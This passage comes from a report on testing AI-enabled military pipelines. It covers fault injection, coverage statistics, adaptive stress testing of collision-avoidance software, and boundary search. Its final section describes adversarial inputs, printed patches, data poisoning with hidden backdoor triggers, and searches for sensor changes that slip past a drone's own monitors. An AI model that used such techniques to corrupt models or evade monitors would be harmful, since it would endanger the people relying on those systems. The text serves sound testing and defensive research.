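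Engineers have long tested conventional computer systems by injecting message faults. Researchers at the University of Michigan used a tool called Doctor to drop messages intermittently between neighbouring computers, then used the results to check a model of message delivery. Messages between AI agents are harder to test, because an agent can pass on a wrong conclusion in a well-formed message.

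Injecting a wrong recommendation tests the operator at the end of the chain, and how long they take to decide matters as much as whether they reject it. This test also needs the strictest safety rule, which is that a planted target must never be able to leave the exercise. Planted records must not be able to leave it either, so testers should work on a copy of the database.

### Coverage and detection delay

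Coverage is the share of injected faults that the system detects and handles correctly. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. Arlat and colleagues split that time into the fault's dormancy, before it causes an error, and the latency between the error and its detection. Both may last seconds for a failed radar, but a stale record can lie dormant for years and then cause an error within minutes of someone using it.

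The two measures combine in a coverage function, *C*(*t*), the probability that the system has handled a fault within time *t*. Testers estimate it as

*C*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of experiments and *N*(*t*) the number in which the system had coped by time *t*. The curve rises and then levels off below 1, because the system never handles some faults at all. Every experiment has to stop at some point, so testers cannot tell a fault that the system would have caught an hour later from one it would never have caught. Stopping early therefore makes the final coverage look worse than it is.

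Arlat and colleagues found that the final level of *C*(*t*) mattered much more than the delay in detection, as long as detection was quick compared with the time between faults. That condition holds for a railway computer that has a fault every few months. An air-defence crew also has to act before the missile hits, so it needs the value of *C*(*t*) at the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm.

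An overall coverage figure can hide a class of faults that the pipeline never handles. In an invented campaign, testers inject 2,000 faults and the pipeline handles 1,900, so its coverage is 95 percent, with the usual 95 percent confidence interval of about one point either way. The 100 misses include all 40 of the stale-data faults that the testers injected, while the pipeline handles 96.9 percent of the other faults. With no successes in 40 attempts, its true coverage of stale-data faults is probably below 7 or 8 percent.

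The one-point margin accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of faults. Stale data made up only 2 percent of the faults in this campaign. If it made up a fifth of the faults in service, coverage would be about 78 percent with the same software and test results. And if only 1,700 of the 1,900 successes came soon enough for anyone to act on them, useful coverage was 85 percent even with the original mix of faults.

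The Delta-4 results have a similar weakness. On their more optimistic assumptions, Arlat and colleagues estimated that the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure. That estimate depended almost entirely on the five experiments, out of 4,019, in which all three healthy machines dropped out. With so few events, statistical uncertainty put the range at 800 to 4,000 times, even though the coverage figure behind the estimate had looked very precise, at between 99.34 and 99.70 percent.

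A fault injection campaign cannot show how often a system will fail, because the testers decide how often faults occur. To get a failure rate, engineers have to multiply the share of injected faults that cause a failure by the rate at which faults arise in service. For fielded military AI, data on that second rate are mostly unpublished, and in some cases nobody may have collected them.

### Measuring whether a stage damps or amplifies an error

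Testers can't tell from a whole pipeline's coverage where an error grew, so they run the same recorded or simulated scenario twice, once without a fault and once with one, and compare the outputs of every stage. A stage's gain is the difference between the two runs in its output divided by the difference in its input. A stage with a gain above 1 amplifies the error.

A gain measured at one fault size may not hold at another. In an invented example, testers add 50 metres to a radar's range readings and the tracker's estimate moves by 20 metres, a gain of 0.4. With a 100-metre fault, the estimate moves by 40 metres. With a 150-metre fault, the tracker loses the aircraft, follows a nearby one instead and is wrong by 900 metres, a gain of 6. Testers therefore need to test several fault sizes at each stage, and automated search can help them find where the gain jumps.

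Later stages of the pipeline output a label or a ranking, so testers can't measure their errors in metres, but they can count the runs that go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 track errors lead to 30 wrong labels, 24 of those put the wrong target at the top of the list, and operators approve 12 of the 24. The identification stage stopped 70 percent of the errors that reached it, the ranking stage stopped 20 percent, and the operators stopped half. The ranking stage therefore looks like the best place for a new check.

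The stages aren't independent, so testing each one separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong overall rate. Errors that survive identification are likely to be the convincing ones, and an operator who rejects nine out of ten crude errors on a test bench may accept most of those that reach the console in the assembled pipeline. Testers should measure how far each error spreads as well as the share of runs in which an error gets through. They can do this by counting the wrong outputs that follow from each wrong input, since a mistyped grid reference spoils one target while a wrong clock spoils every track.

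Many AI models give different answers to the same input, so two fault-free runs may differ as much as a fault-free run and one with an injected fault. Testers have to repeat the fault-free run enough times to know how much the output varies by itself, and count only larger differences as effects of the fault.

Some of this analysis can begin before there is anything to test. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the human's and the machine's steps side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and trace what would follow if that information were wrong, unstable or late. Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends a landing order when an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. If the recommendation is too hard to understand in the time available, the controller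 may start to ignore the software, or may accept its advice without understanding it.

Larwood and colleagues also describe how neighbouring stages interact. A light that turns from red to green at 50 percent will flicker when the reading hovers around 50. The next stage may amplify the flicker if it is just as sensitive, but will damp it if it reacts only to larger changes. They ran no experiment, so their method is useful mainly for deciding where to inject faults.

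### Faults in combination

The Gettysburg shootdown showed that testing single faults is not enough. A trial might vary ten conditions, each at three levels. For example, the IFF equipment might be working, intermittent or dead, and the watch fully briefed, partly briefed or not briefed. The ten conditions would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At five minutes each, the pace of the Delta-4 experiments, testing them all would take 205 days.

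Combinatorial designs shorten the list by covering every pair of levels rather than every combination. Ten three-level factors have 405 such pairs, and one run covers 45 of them. The L27 design, long published in statistics handbooks, handles up to 13 three-level factors in 27 runs, with every pair of levels occurring together in exactly three runs. Those 27 runs would take a little over two hours. Designs that require each pair to occur at least once, rather than three times, need about 15 runs.

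Such a plan would combine a dead IFF system with an unbriefed watch in three runs. If that pair always causes a misidentification, all three runs will fail, which helps testers distinguish it from the other pairs in those runs. But the Gettysburg's data link had also been failing for weeks. If the accident needed all three conditions, L27 might not include the combination, because the same ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations of settings and 27 runs are not guaranteed to cover them all. Designs that cover every three-way combination exist, but they need more runs.

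One severe fault can also mask the effects of the others. Each level appears in nine of the 27 runs, so if a complete radar failure makes the system fail in every run that includes it, testers learn nothing about the other factors from a third of the campaign. Testers can avoid this by choosing levels that strain the system without disabling it.

The designs also leave out timing, and a second fault does most harm while the system is still handling the first. Arlat and colleagues account for this by lowering the coverage figure. To a first approximation, effective coverage is *C* × (1 − *λT*), where *C* is the original coverage, *λ* is the rate at which further faults arrive and *T* is the average time taken to handle one. With 95 percent coverage, one further fault an hour and three minutes to handle each, effective coverage is about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and combat would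 probably be worse, because an opponent has a strong incentive to make faults arrive together.

### Experiments on military and other AI systems

Published fault-injection experiments on military AI are rare. The clearest recent one is in *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), from SERC, a US systems-engineering research network. A Virginia Tech team led the work, and the Pentagon's developmental testing office funded it. In a simulated task of finding a safe path through a minefield, the team compared a degraded AI model with a strategy built on their framework, and the strategy hit fewer mines. SERC's public summary does not give the number of mines or runs, so the result shows that the approach can help but not by how much.

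The framework gives more detail on what to measure. Its testable requirements cover detecting degraded performance, finding the cause, the operator's readiness, and retesting after a response. A system could therefore detect a fault promptly and still fail because its crew was not ready to take over.

Most of the numbers come from civilian experiments on conventional computers. In tests with Xception, a tool from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, up to 73 percent of the faults injected into certain parts of a processor produced wrong results that went undetected. The tests ran on a 1990s parallel computer, so the rate is a poor guide to current hardware, but they show that a corrupted computation does not necessarily crash or raise an alarm.

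### Minab as a possible stale-data fault

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ. Writing for HuffPost Greece in July, Σγούρδου (2026) cited a CNN figure of 168 schoolgirls. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so every account of the cause relies on what officials have told reporters.

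*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which is the fullest. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. At least some analysts noticed, but the change never reached the main targeting database. Officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to the CNN report, military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

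The cause is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. If the database was wrong, software that passed the entry on unchanged would have worked as specified, but it would not have stopped the error. In the engineers' terms, the fault would be the record that nobody updated, the error would be the school's military label in the target list, and the failure would be the strike. Whether anyone should have expected the software to catch the error depends on its specification, and Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely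 ask for features that catch such errors.

Testers could reproduce a fault of this kind without knowing who was to blame at Minab. They would take a copy of a targeting database, pick sites whose use is known to have changed, and restore the old entries. They would give the pipeline current imagery and, in some runs, an analyst's warning. They would record whether the software flagged the contradiction, whether the flag reached the person approving the strike, and how long that took. They would need to run the test at the pace of a real campaign, because a reviewer who checks ten targets a day may catch an outdated entry that they would miss among hundreds.

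A stale record is hard to catch because it has the right format and was once true. Checking its date helps only if the date records when someone last looked at the site, and a clerk can renew an entry without looking. Testers should therefore give some of the injected stale records recent dates.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Evidence partly supports sceptics' objection that a campaign measures how a system copes with the testers' faults, which may have little in common with faults that occur in service. Hsueh and colleagues describe Swedish experiments in which radiation mostly caused errors on a processor's address lines, while disturbances to its power supply mostly affected control signals. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, compared three physical methods and one software method on MARS,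 a fault-tolerant real-time computer. Earlier work on the same machine had found that the physical methods produced different types of error and exercised different detectors. A coverage figure obtained with one method may therefore not hold for another.

One way to judge whether fault injection is realistic enough is to check that it produces the same errors as real faults, in roughly the same proportions. A flipped bit has the same effect whether a cosmic ray or a tester flipped it, and a database entry is equally wrong whether an overworked analyst or a test engineer is responsible. Matching the errors is often achievable for electronics but harder for human mistakes, which tend to come with the fatigue or haste that caused them.

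It is better to build the fault list from past incidents, because a campaign of random bit flips would have included none of the faults below. Yu and colleagues describe a loop in which engineers write up each failure, look for recurring patterns, and inject those patterns into the repaired system and its successors. The Dhahran incident would add a clock left running for 100 hours. The Gettysburg incident would add a broken IFF system together with a watch team that nobody had told about it. If the officials' account is right, the Minab incident would add a building whose use had changed.

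Incident lists also have gaps, because they contain only failures that someone noticed and recorded. Commercial records lean towards obvious failures, such as the 173 ChatGPT outages that Yu and colleagues report for 2023. A targeting tool that keeps running but gives wrong outputs with high confidence may leave no incident report. Injection tools also don't cover all the known causes of failure. Yu and colleagues include outdated models and wrong file paths among the real causes of failure in AI services, but the injection tools they describe for those services simulate faults in data, programming interfaces and networks, and attacks from outside. A new model has no incidents to learn from, so testers have to use those of its predecessors.

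Testers could provide better evidence by making predictions that later incidents could prove wrong. Before a pipeline enters service, they would publish, at least within the defence department, its coverage for each class of fault, measured on the assembled system with its crew. About 300 injections in a class without a miss would support a claim of more than 99 percent coverage, provided the injections were independent and typical of that class. Investigators would then compare every later incident with these predictions. If most incidents belonged to the listed classes, and faults got through about as often as predicted, injection results would deserve substantial weight in decisions to field a system. If the serious incidents kept coming from classes nobody had thought to inject, more testing of the same kind would add little. The comparison requires armed forces to record what their pipelines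 did and investigators to release enough of those records, which they have not yet done for Minab.

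## Searching for the conditions where performance collapses

A fault-injection campaign covers only the disturbances testers thought of, at the sizes they chose. In the invented tracker example, a campaign that stopped at 100 metres of radar error would have missed the jump at 150. The case for testing before deployment depends on finding such points. Much of the published evidence comes from aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers have spent decades looking for very rare failures in software that detects a threat and gives the pilot instructions.

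### One disturbance at a time

The simplest search varies one disturbance, holds everything else fixed and plots performance against severity. In a hypothetical example, a pipeline identifies 95 percent of aircraft correctly when jamming is at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 40 percent when it is at 60. A test at 55 helps to show whether performance falls steadily or suddenly between those points. If it falls steadily, the result will be about 68 percent, and each time the tester halves the interval again, the drop across it will also halve. If it falls suddenly, almost all of the 55-percentage-point drop will occur in one half of the interval, however many times the tester halves it.

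How finely testers should divide the range of conditions depends on what the crew can observe. If operators can measure jamming only to the nearest 5 units, a performance drop spread over 2 units gives them no more warning than a sudden one. Testers also need enough runs at each test point. With 100 runs, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small dips between neighbouring test points may be noise.

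Scoring can make a small change look like a collapse, or hide a real one. A drone that passes one metre outside a forbidden area and a drone that passes one metre inside it have flown almost the same path, but under a pass/fail score one passes and the other fails. Averaging can hide a sudden failure. If the pipeline fails abruptly at 52 in rain, 55 in haze and 58 in clear air, the average over many kinds of weather shows a gradual decline that doesn't occur in any single mission. Testers should plot the underlying measurements as well as the scores, and plot each condition separately.

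Once testers know that the pipeline passes at 0 and fails at 100, they can locate a single clean crossing from pass to fail by bisection. They test the midpoint, keep the half with one passing end and one failing end, and repeat. After *n* runs the remaining interval is 1/2ⁿ of the range, so seven runs narrow it to 1/128, or 0.8 percent. A sweep in steps of 1 percent would take 99 runs.

Bisection fails when results are noisy because it never returns to a half of the range it has discarded. Suppose testers are looking for the severity at which the pass rate falls to 50 percent. At a severity where the pipeline passes 60 percent of the time, a single run sends the search the wrong way four times in ten. Distinguishing 60 percent from 50 with reasonable confidence takes about 100 runs at that severity.

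Bisection also fails when performance crosses the failure threshold more than once. If a pipeline fails between 30 and 40, recovers, and fails again above 70, the first midpoint passes, so the search moves up and settles on 70 without testing the lower band. Such behaviour is common in at least one kind of autonomous system. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested lacked a property they call rationality, meaning that an autopilot that passes a hard version of a test also passes the easier ones. A cautious tester therefore starts with widely spaced points across the whole range, repeats runs where the results vary, and bisects only between points where the outcome clearly changes.

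### Adaptive stress testing

Sweeps become impractical when many disturbances vary at once and each changes from second to second, as in a real engagement. Combinatorial designs need fewer runs, but testers choose all of them before the first run. For a long time experts chose the hardest cases by hand. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (1996) simulated about two million encounters between aircraft carrying TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. The laboratory set climb rates and accelerations slightly beyond their usual values and timed manoeuvres to be as awkward as possible.

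Adaptive stress testing automates the choice by using the result of each run to pick the next. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method in full in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and everything the system reacts to. The disturbances are whatever varies by chance, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres, and testers use data or expert judgement to give each one a probability. They also define a failure event that the simulator can check for. For collision avoidance, this is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

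The objective is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in the failure event.

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at that moment, and *p* is the probability of that disturbance in that state. (For quantities that vary continuously, *p* is a probability density, so the product ranks failures without giving the chance of any of them.)

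The search objective should include probability because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, no autopilot could avoid an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. In a hypothetical case, one failure requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three independent events that each have a probability of 1 in 20. The search should return the first failure because the second has an overall probability of only 1 in 8,000, even though each of its events is more likely.

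The search is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a score. At each step it picks a disturbance and adds the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to its score, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. If the run ends in failure, the algorithm also receives a bonus. If not, it loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus the most likely failure scores highest. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000.

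Lee and colleagues used a version that builds a tree of possible sequences and spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, while still trying neglected ones. The algorithm doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. The team had received its test system as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the algorithm controlled only the random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its chance events. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly, which lets engineers study it. A force that buys a closed AI model could use the same approach if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

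### What the search found in ACAS X

The system was a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. TCAS chooses the instruction using hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks it up in a table that a computer has optimised by weighing the penalty for a collision against smaller penalties for needless or confusing alerts.

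Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches on encounters between two aircraft, starting from positions typical of US radar data, and 18 of them ended in a near mid-air collision. They ran another 100 with three aircraft converging on one point, and 25 did. Random sampling found no failures in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. These rates measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails, because most of the sequences involved flying that pilots would hardly ever do.

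In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The instruction to climb was right when the system gave it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the aircraft was below the other and climbing towards it. In the three-aircraft cases, the search exposed a flaw in how aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two, and then all three received the same vertical instruction and closed on each other without separating.

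The ACAS X developers already knew about this flaw, and in 2018 both they and the TCAS team were working on it. Finding it is good evidence that the search detects real defects, but weaker evidence that it detects unknown ones. The results informed the team's work and contributed to the certification case, but Lee and colleagues do not credit the search with any specific design change.

The best-documented changes came earlier and by other means. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of retuning over 15 months. The team ran each version on more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of modelled ones, and inspected hundreds by hand. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict.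 The designers raised the optimisation's penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. By the last round, reversals were about two-thirds less frequent than with TCAS. Alerts telling a pilot to climb or descend through another aircraft's altitude went from 54 percent more frequent than with TCAS to 53 percent less frequent. As a side effect, there were 6 percent more alerts that started mild and had to be strengthened.

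The reversals happened often enough to appear in ordinary data, so automated search is most useful for failures that are too rare to show up there. It can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to near collisions with ACAS X but not TCAS, and among a second set of 2,700 they found 22 with the opposite result. One case resulted from a deliberate trade-off in ACAS X, which alerts later to avoid many needless alarms but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A force that replaces its models every few months could use this method to look for what an update has made worse.

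An overall improvement can hide such losses. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The revised version's safety benefit was 16 to 24 percent greater when pilots followed instructions, and it gave about 60 percent fewer instructions. But between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried a system.

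Even after all this simulation, developers found several performance issues when they flew 279 scripted encounters, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). A nine-month evaluation in ordinary flying then showed that the early-warning logic and the tracker needed further changes. This gives some support to people who favour learning in use, although simulation had already removed the worst behaviour.

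### Mapping the boundary

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failures, but a commander deciding where to send a vehicle needs to know where safe operation ends. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to help find those limits. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, use it to search for what they call performance boundaries, regions of nonlinear failure points. In one simulated mission, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale gave the vehicle enough room to avoid a collision, but it then calculated that the remaining route was too long for its fuel and turned back.

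The tool starts with a set of simulated missions and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a quick statistical approximation that predicts a mission's score from its settings, without running the full simulation. The tool then picks new missions in areas where nearby results differ and few missions have been run, adds their results to the surrogate, and repeats. If a mission passes with a weak current and a similar one fails with a slightly stronger current, the next run will probably fall between them. Favouring untested areas keeps the search from using all its runs on the first boundary it finds. At the end, the tool groups missions with similar outcomes and returns pairs of near-identical missions that ended differently.

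Mullins and colleagues compared this search with a Sobol design, which spreads runs across the space more evenly than random sampling. They used artificial functions modelled on the vehicle, so they knew where the true boundaries were. With little noise, the adaptive search put more of its runs close to the boundary than the Sobol design did, but this advantage shrank as noise blurred the boundary. When the standard deviation of the blur reached 0.35, near the top of the range they tried, the adaptive search spread its runs in the same way as the Sobol design.

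Noise on that scale can occur in practice. The team ran 40,000 simulated missions ten times each, with ocean currents and drift in the vehicle's navigation system. In one scenario, the first run succeeded completely, the second was safe but missed its objectives, and the third met its objectives but broke a safety rule. As the drift increased, the boundary between success and failure widened until it filled the whole test space.

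To fix this, the team replaced pass/fail scores with continuous measurements, such as the distance to a waypoint. The boundaries then stayed sharp even when drift made the vehicle miss its target every time. They were also more informative about the software. One pair of missions with different pass/fail scores had followed almost the same path, except that one clipped a forbidden area. A pair from the continuous measurements differed in when the vehicle decided to head for its recovery point. Testers need both kinds of score, because a vehicle with perfectly stable decisions can still fail every mission through poor navigation.

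*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* describes using the method outside the simulator as well, to design field tests for underwater vehicles. The researchers validated these tests on hardware at the US Navy's Keyport test site.

### How rare is the failure?

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search that concentrates on conditions where the system is likely to fail is poor at estimating that probability, because the share of runs that fail depends on which conditions were tested.

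The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw test conditions at random, in the proportions expected in service, and count the failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean record over 3,000 runs therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. More generally, with no failures, the upper bound at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of runs. The runs must be independent, so 3,000 slight variations on 30 recorded scenarios provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate scenarios.

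The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions sampled. Lee and colleagues reproduce figures for one version of ACAS X on several sets of simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions occurred roughly once in 5,700 encounters in a set of about six million, and about once in 53 in another set of 100,000. The measured failure rate differed by a factor of more than 100 between the two sets.

Direct sampling is impractical for the rarest failures. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces the work by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then giving those results less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed identification system coincides with a jammed data link in 1 mission in 1,000. Testers simulate 1,000 missions with both faults, and 50 fail.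 The combination adds 0.05 × 0.001 to the overall failure rate, or 1 failure in 20,000 missions. Direct sampling would need about a million runs to produce 50 such failures.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If an enemy learns about the weakness and jams the link often enough to produce the combination in 1 mission in 10, the same 50 failures imply a rate of 1 in 200. For accidental disturbances, the weights can come from records. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, describes a method from the driverless-car company Waymo that uses data from real driving to look for new failures and estimate their rate in the same campaign. Armed forces have no comparable data for predicting what a capable enemy will do.

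### Drones, ships and air combat

An enemy will use even an unlikely disturbance if it works, so a military search could favour disturbances that are easy to produce or hard to notice over the most likely ones. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) looks for disturbances that a drone's own monitors would miss. These are changes in sensor data that pass the monitors' statistical checks but badly degrade the mission. Such failures are especially dangerous because they trigger no alarm. Red-team trials would need to test whether anyone could physically produce the altered data.

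Other recent work adapts civilian testing methods to new settings. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems whose inner workings are hidden from the testers. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, proposes using OpenSBT, an open-source search tool for automated driving, to find the jamming or spoofing that most disrupts a drone's navigation or target identification. The mechanism should transfer, but so far researchers and the car-parts maker DENSO have validated OpenSBT only on automatic emergency braking, in two simulators.

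*AutoODD* (2025) searches for weather, lighting and backgrounds in which software fails to detect other aircraft. A statistical model chooses what to try next, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, generates the test images. Generating images makes it easy to test scenes that nobody has filmed, but it can also produce false failures, because an image may contain something no camera would record.

The Brazilian Air Force has much of the equipment needed for a large search in air combat. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a simulator that models aircraft, radars, data links and missiles, runs large batches of engagements on demand, and lets human pilots fly in the same scenarios. The project uses it to train autonomous agents and to support pilots' decisions. Testers could also use these batches to look for conditions in which the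 agents fail.

Live tests are far fewer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safety limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. Fourteen passes in random, independent trials would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent. These trials provide stronger evidence than that because skilled pilots were trying to make the software fail in some of them, but they covered a small part of what the aircraft can do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that real air combat will present autonomous aircraft with far more varied inputs and choices than the Pentagon's earlier trials with the same jet did.

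### Simulator flaws and missing parameters

A search for failures can also find ones caused by mistakes in the simulator. Lee and colleagues encountered a mild example, in which some near collisions began when one pilot suddenly manoeuvred towards a passing aircraft. Real pilots would already have received a traffic alert and would be less likely to make that mistake, but the simulator left out the effect of those alerts, so the failures looked more probable than they were. Li and colleagues similarly criticise many driving-test methods for generating situations that no vehicle with ordinary brakes could survive, then attributing the crash to the autopilot.

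Testers can identify many false failures after the search by checking whether any response would have prevented each failure, replaying it in a second simulator built by different people, and testing the remaining cases on hardware. The 2026 white paper cites work that uses several simulators together for this purpose. These checks are practical because a search leaves only a short list of cases to examine.

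The opposite error is harder to correct. If the simulator is too forgiving, the search finds no failures in a region where the real system would fail, so there is no case to replay. The only remedy is to use some of the live trials in regions where the search found no failures, which test managers may resist because they expect those trials to be uneventful.

A search also cannot find a failure that depends on something it does not vary. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed collision-avoidance instructions after a fixed delay. A search with obedient pilots could not produce an accident like the one over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when two aircraft collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. EUROCONTROL's later study included a pilot who ignored the collision-avoidance instruction, and found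 that the safety benefit of the revised ACAS X was about 47 percent greater than that of TCAS in those cases. Similarly, a search over missile speed, approach angle and jamming would have missed the Patriot failure at Dhahran unless it also varied how long the battery had been running.

Adding a parameter to the search is easy once someone has thought of it, and incident reports and experienced operators are good sources of candidates. But each added parameter enlarges the search space, so surrogate models need more runs to cover it. The evidence supports only the claim that, given a realistic simulator and a list of parameters, adaptive search finds rare failures that random sampling misses in the same number of runs. People still have to draw up the list from what they know about how the system will be used.

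### A blind trial

Researchers could measure how much that dependence matters. One team would take a copy of a real pipeline and plant, say, 20 collapse points modelled on past incidents. Some would depend on conditions that testers usually vary, and others on conditions they usually leave fixed, such as running time or a change of watch. Three other teams would then search for the collapse points with equal computing budgets, without knowing what was planted. One team would use adaptive search, another would spread its runs evenly across the conditions, and the third would rely on the judgement of experienced operators.

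The second half of the trial would use hardware and crews. Testers would run some missions at the boundaries the search had predicted and others well inside the regions it had marked as safe. Fifty missions in the safe regions without a failure would put an upper bound of about 6 percent on the failure rate there. That is a modest assurance, but more than any published military test of this kind provides.

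If the searchers found most of the planted points and hardware tests confirmed the predicted boundaries, delaying fielding for testing would be easier to justify. If they found only the points that depended on the usual parameters, a force would do better to restrict the system to conditions it had tested and carefully record what happens in service, which would supply the missing parameters. If the system often failed in the supposedly safe regions, the simulator would not be good enough to support a decision to field it, however efficient the search.

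## Red-team attacks in the laboratory and in the field

A weakness that researchers find in the laboratory matters in the field only if an enemy can exploit it or bad weather can trigger it there. Laboratory researchers usually give themselves complete knowledge of the model and full control of its inputs. An enemy may not know which model a drone carries, and any attack has to work despite glare, distance, movement and the defender's security. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), published by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledges that laboratory findings do not necessarily reflect how well such attacks would work in real operations.

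### Corruptions, adversarial inputs, patches and poisoning

A natural corruption is an unintended loss of image quality, such as motion blur, fog, rain on a lens or sensor noise. Testers usually add these effects to clean images digitally and vary their severity. The results give a baseline for judging attacks. If ordinary fog hides half the vehicles in a scene, it is a bigger problem than an attack that hides a tenth of them in clear weather.

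An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered with calculated changes to make a model err. The changes can be too small for a person to notice because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the results. The weights are equal in size, but some are negative. If random noise shifts every pixel slightly up or down, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 100 times the effect of one pixel. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can move the total by 10,000 times the effect of one pixel. Real networks are more complicated, but the same arithmetic helps explain why a model that tolerates noise can still fail under attack. According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate AI this way when they controlled its input.

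A physical patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in the scene, for example on a vehicle's roof. The attacker needs no access to the camera or its files, but the pattern must still work after printing and across the angles, distances and lighting conditions in which the camera sees it.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. The attacker may simply make the model perform worse, or may plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in its input. Ordinary acceptance tests tend to miss backdoors because the test images do not contain the trigger.

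### Printed patches seen from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared adversarial patches tested on a computer with patches tested outdoors. They attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector, which they had trained to find cars in overhead photographs. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. One design covered part of a car's roof, another surrounded the car with three strips on the ground, and a third used strips on two sides only.

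In the digital tests, they pasted the patches into photographs of a street taken from about 40 metres up. They repeated the tests with simulated weather, giving each image one of seven treatments at random: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. The table gives mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A perfect detector scores 100.

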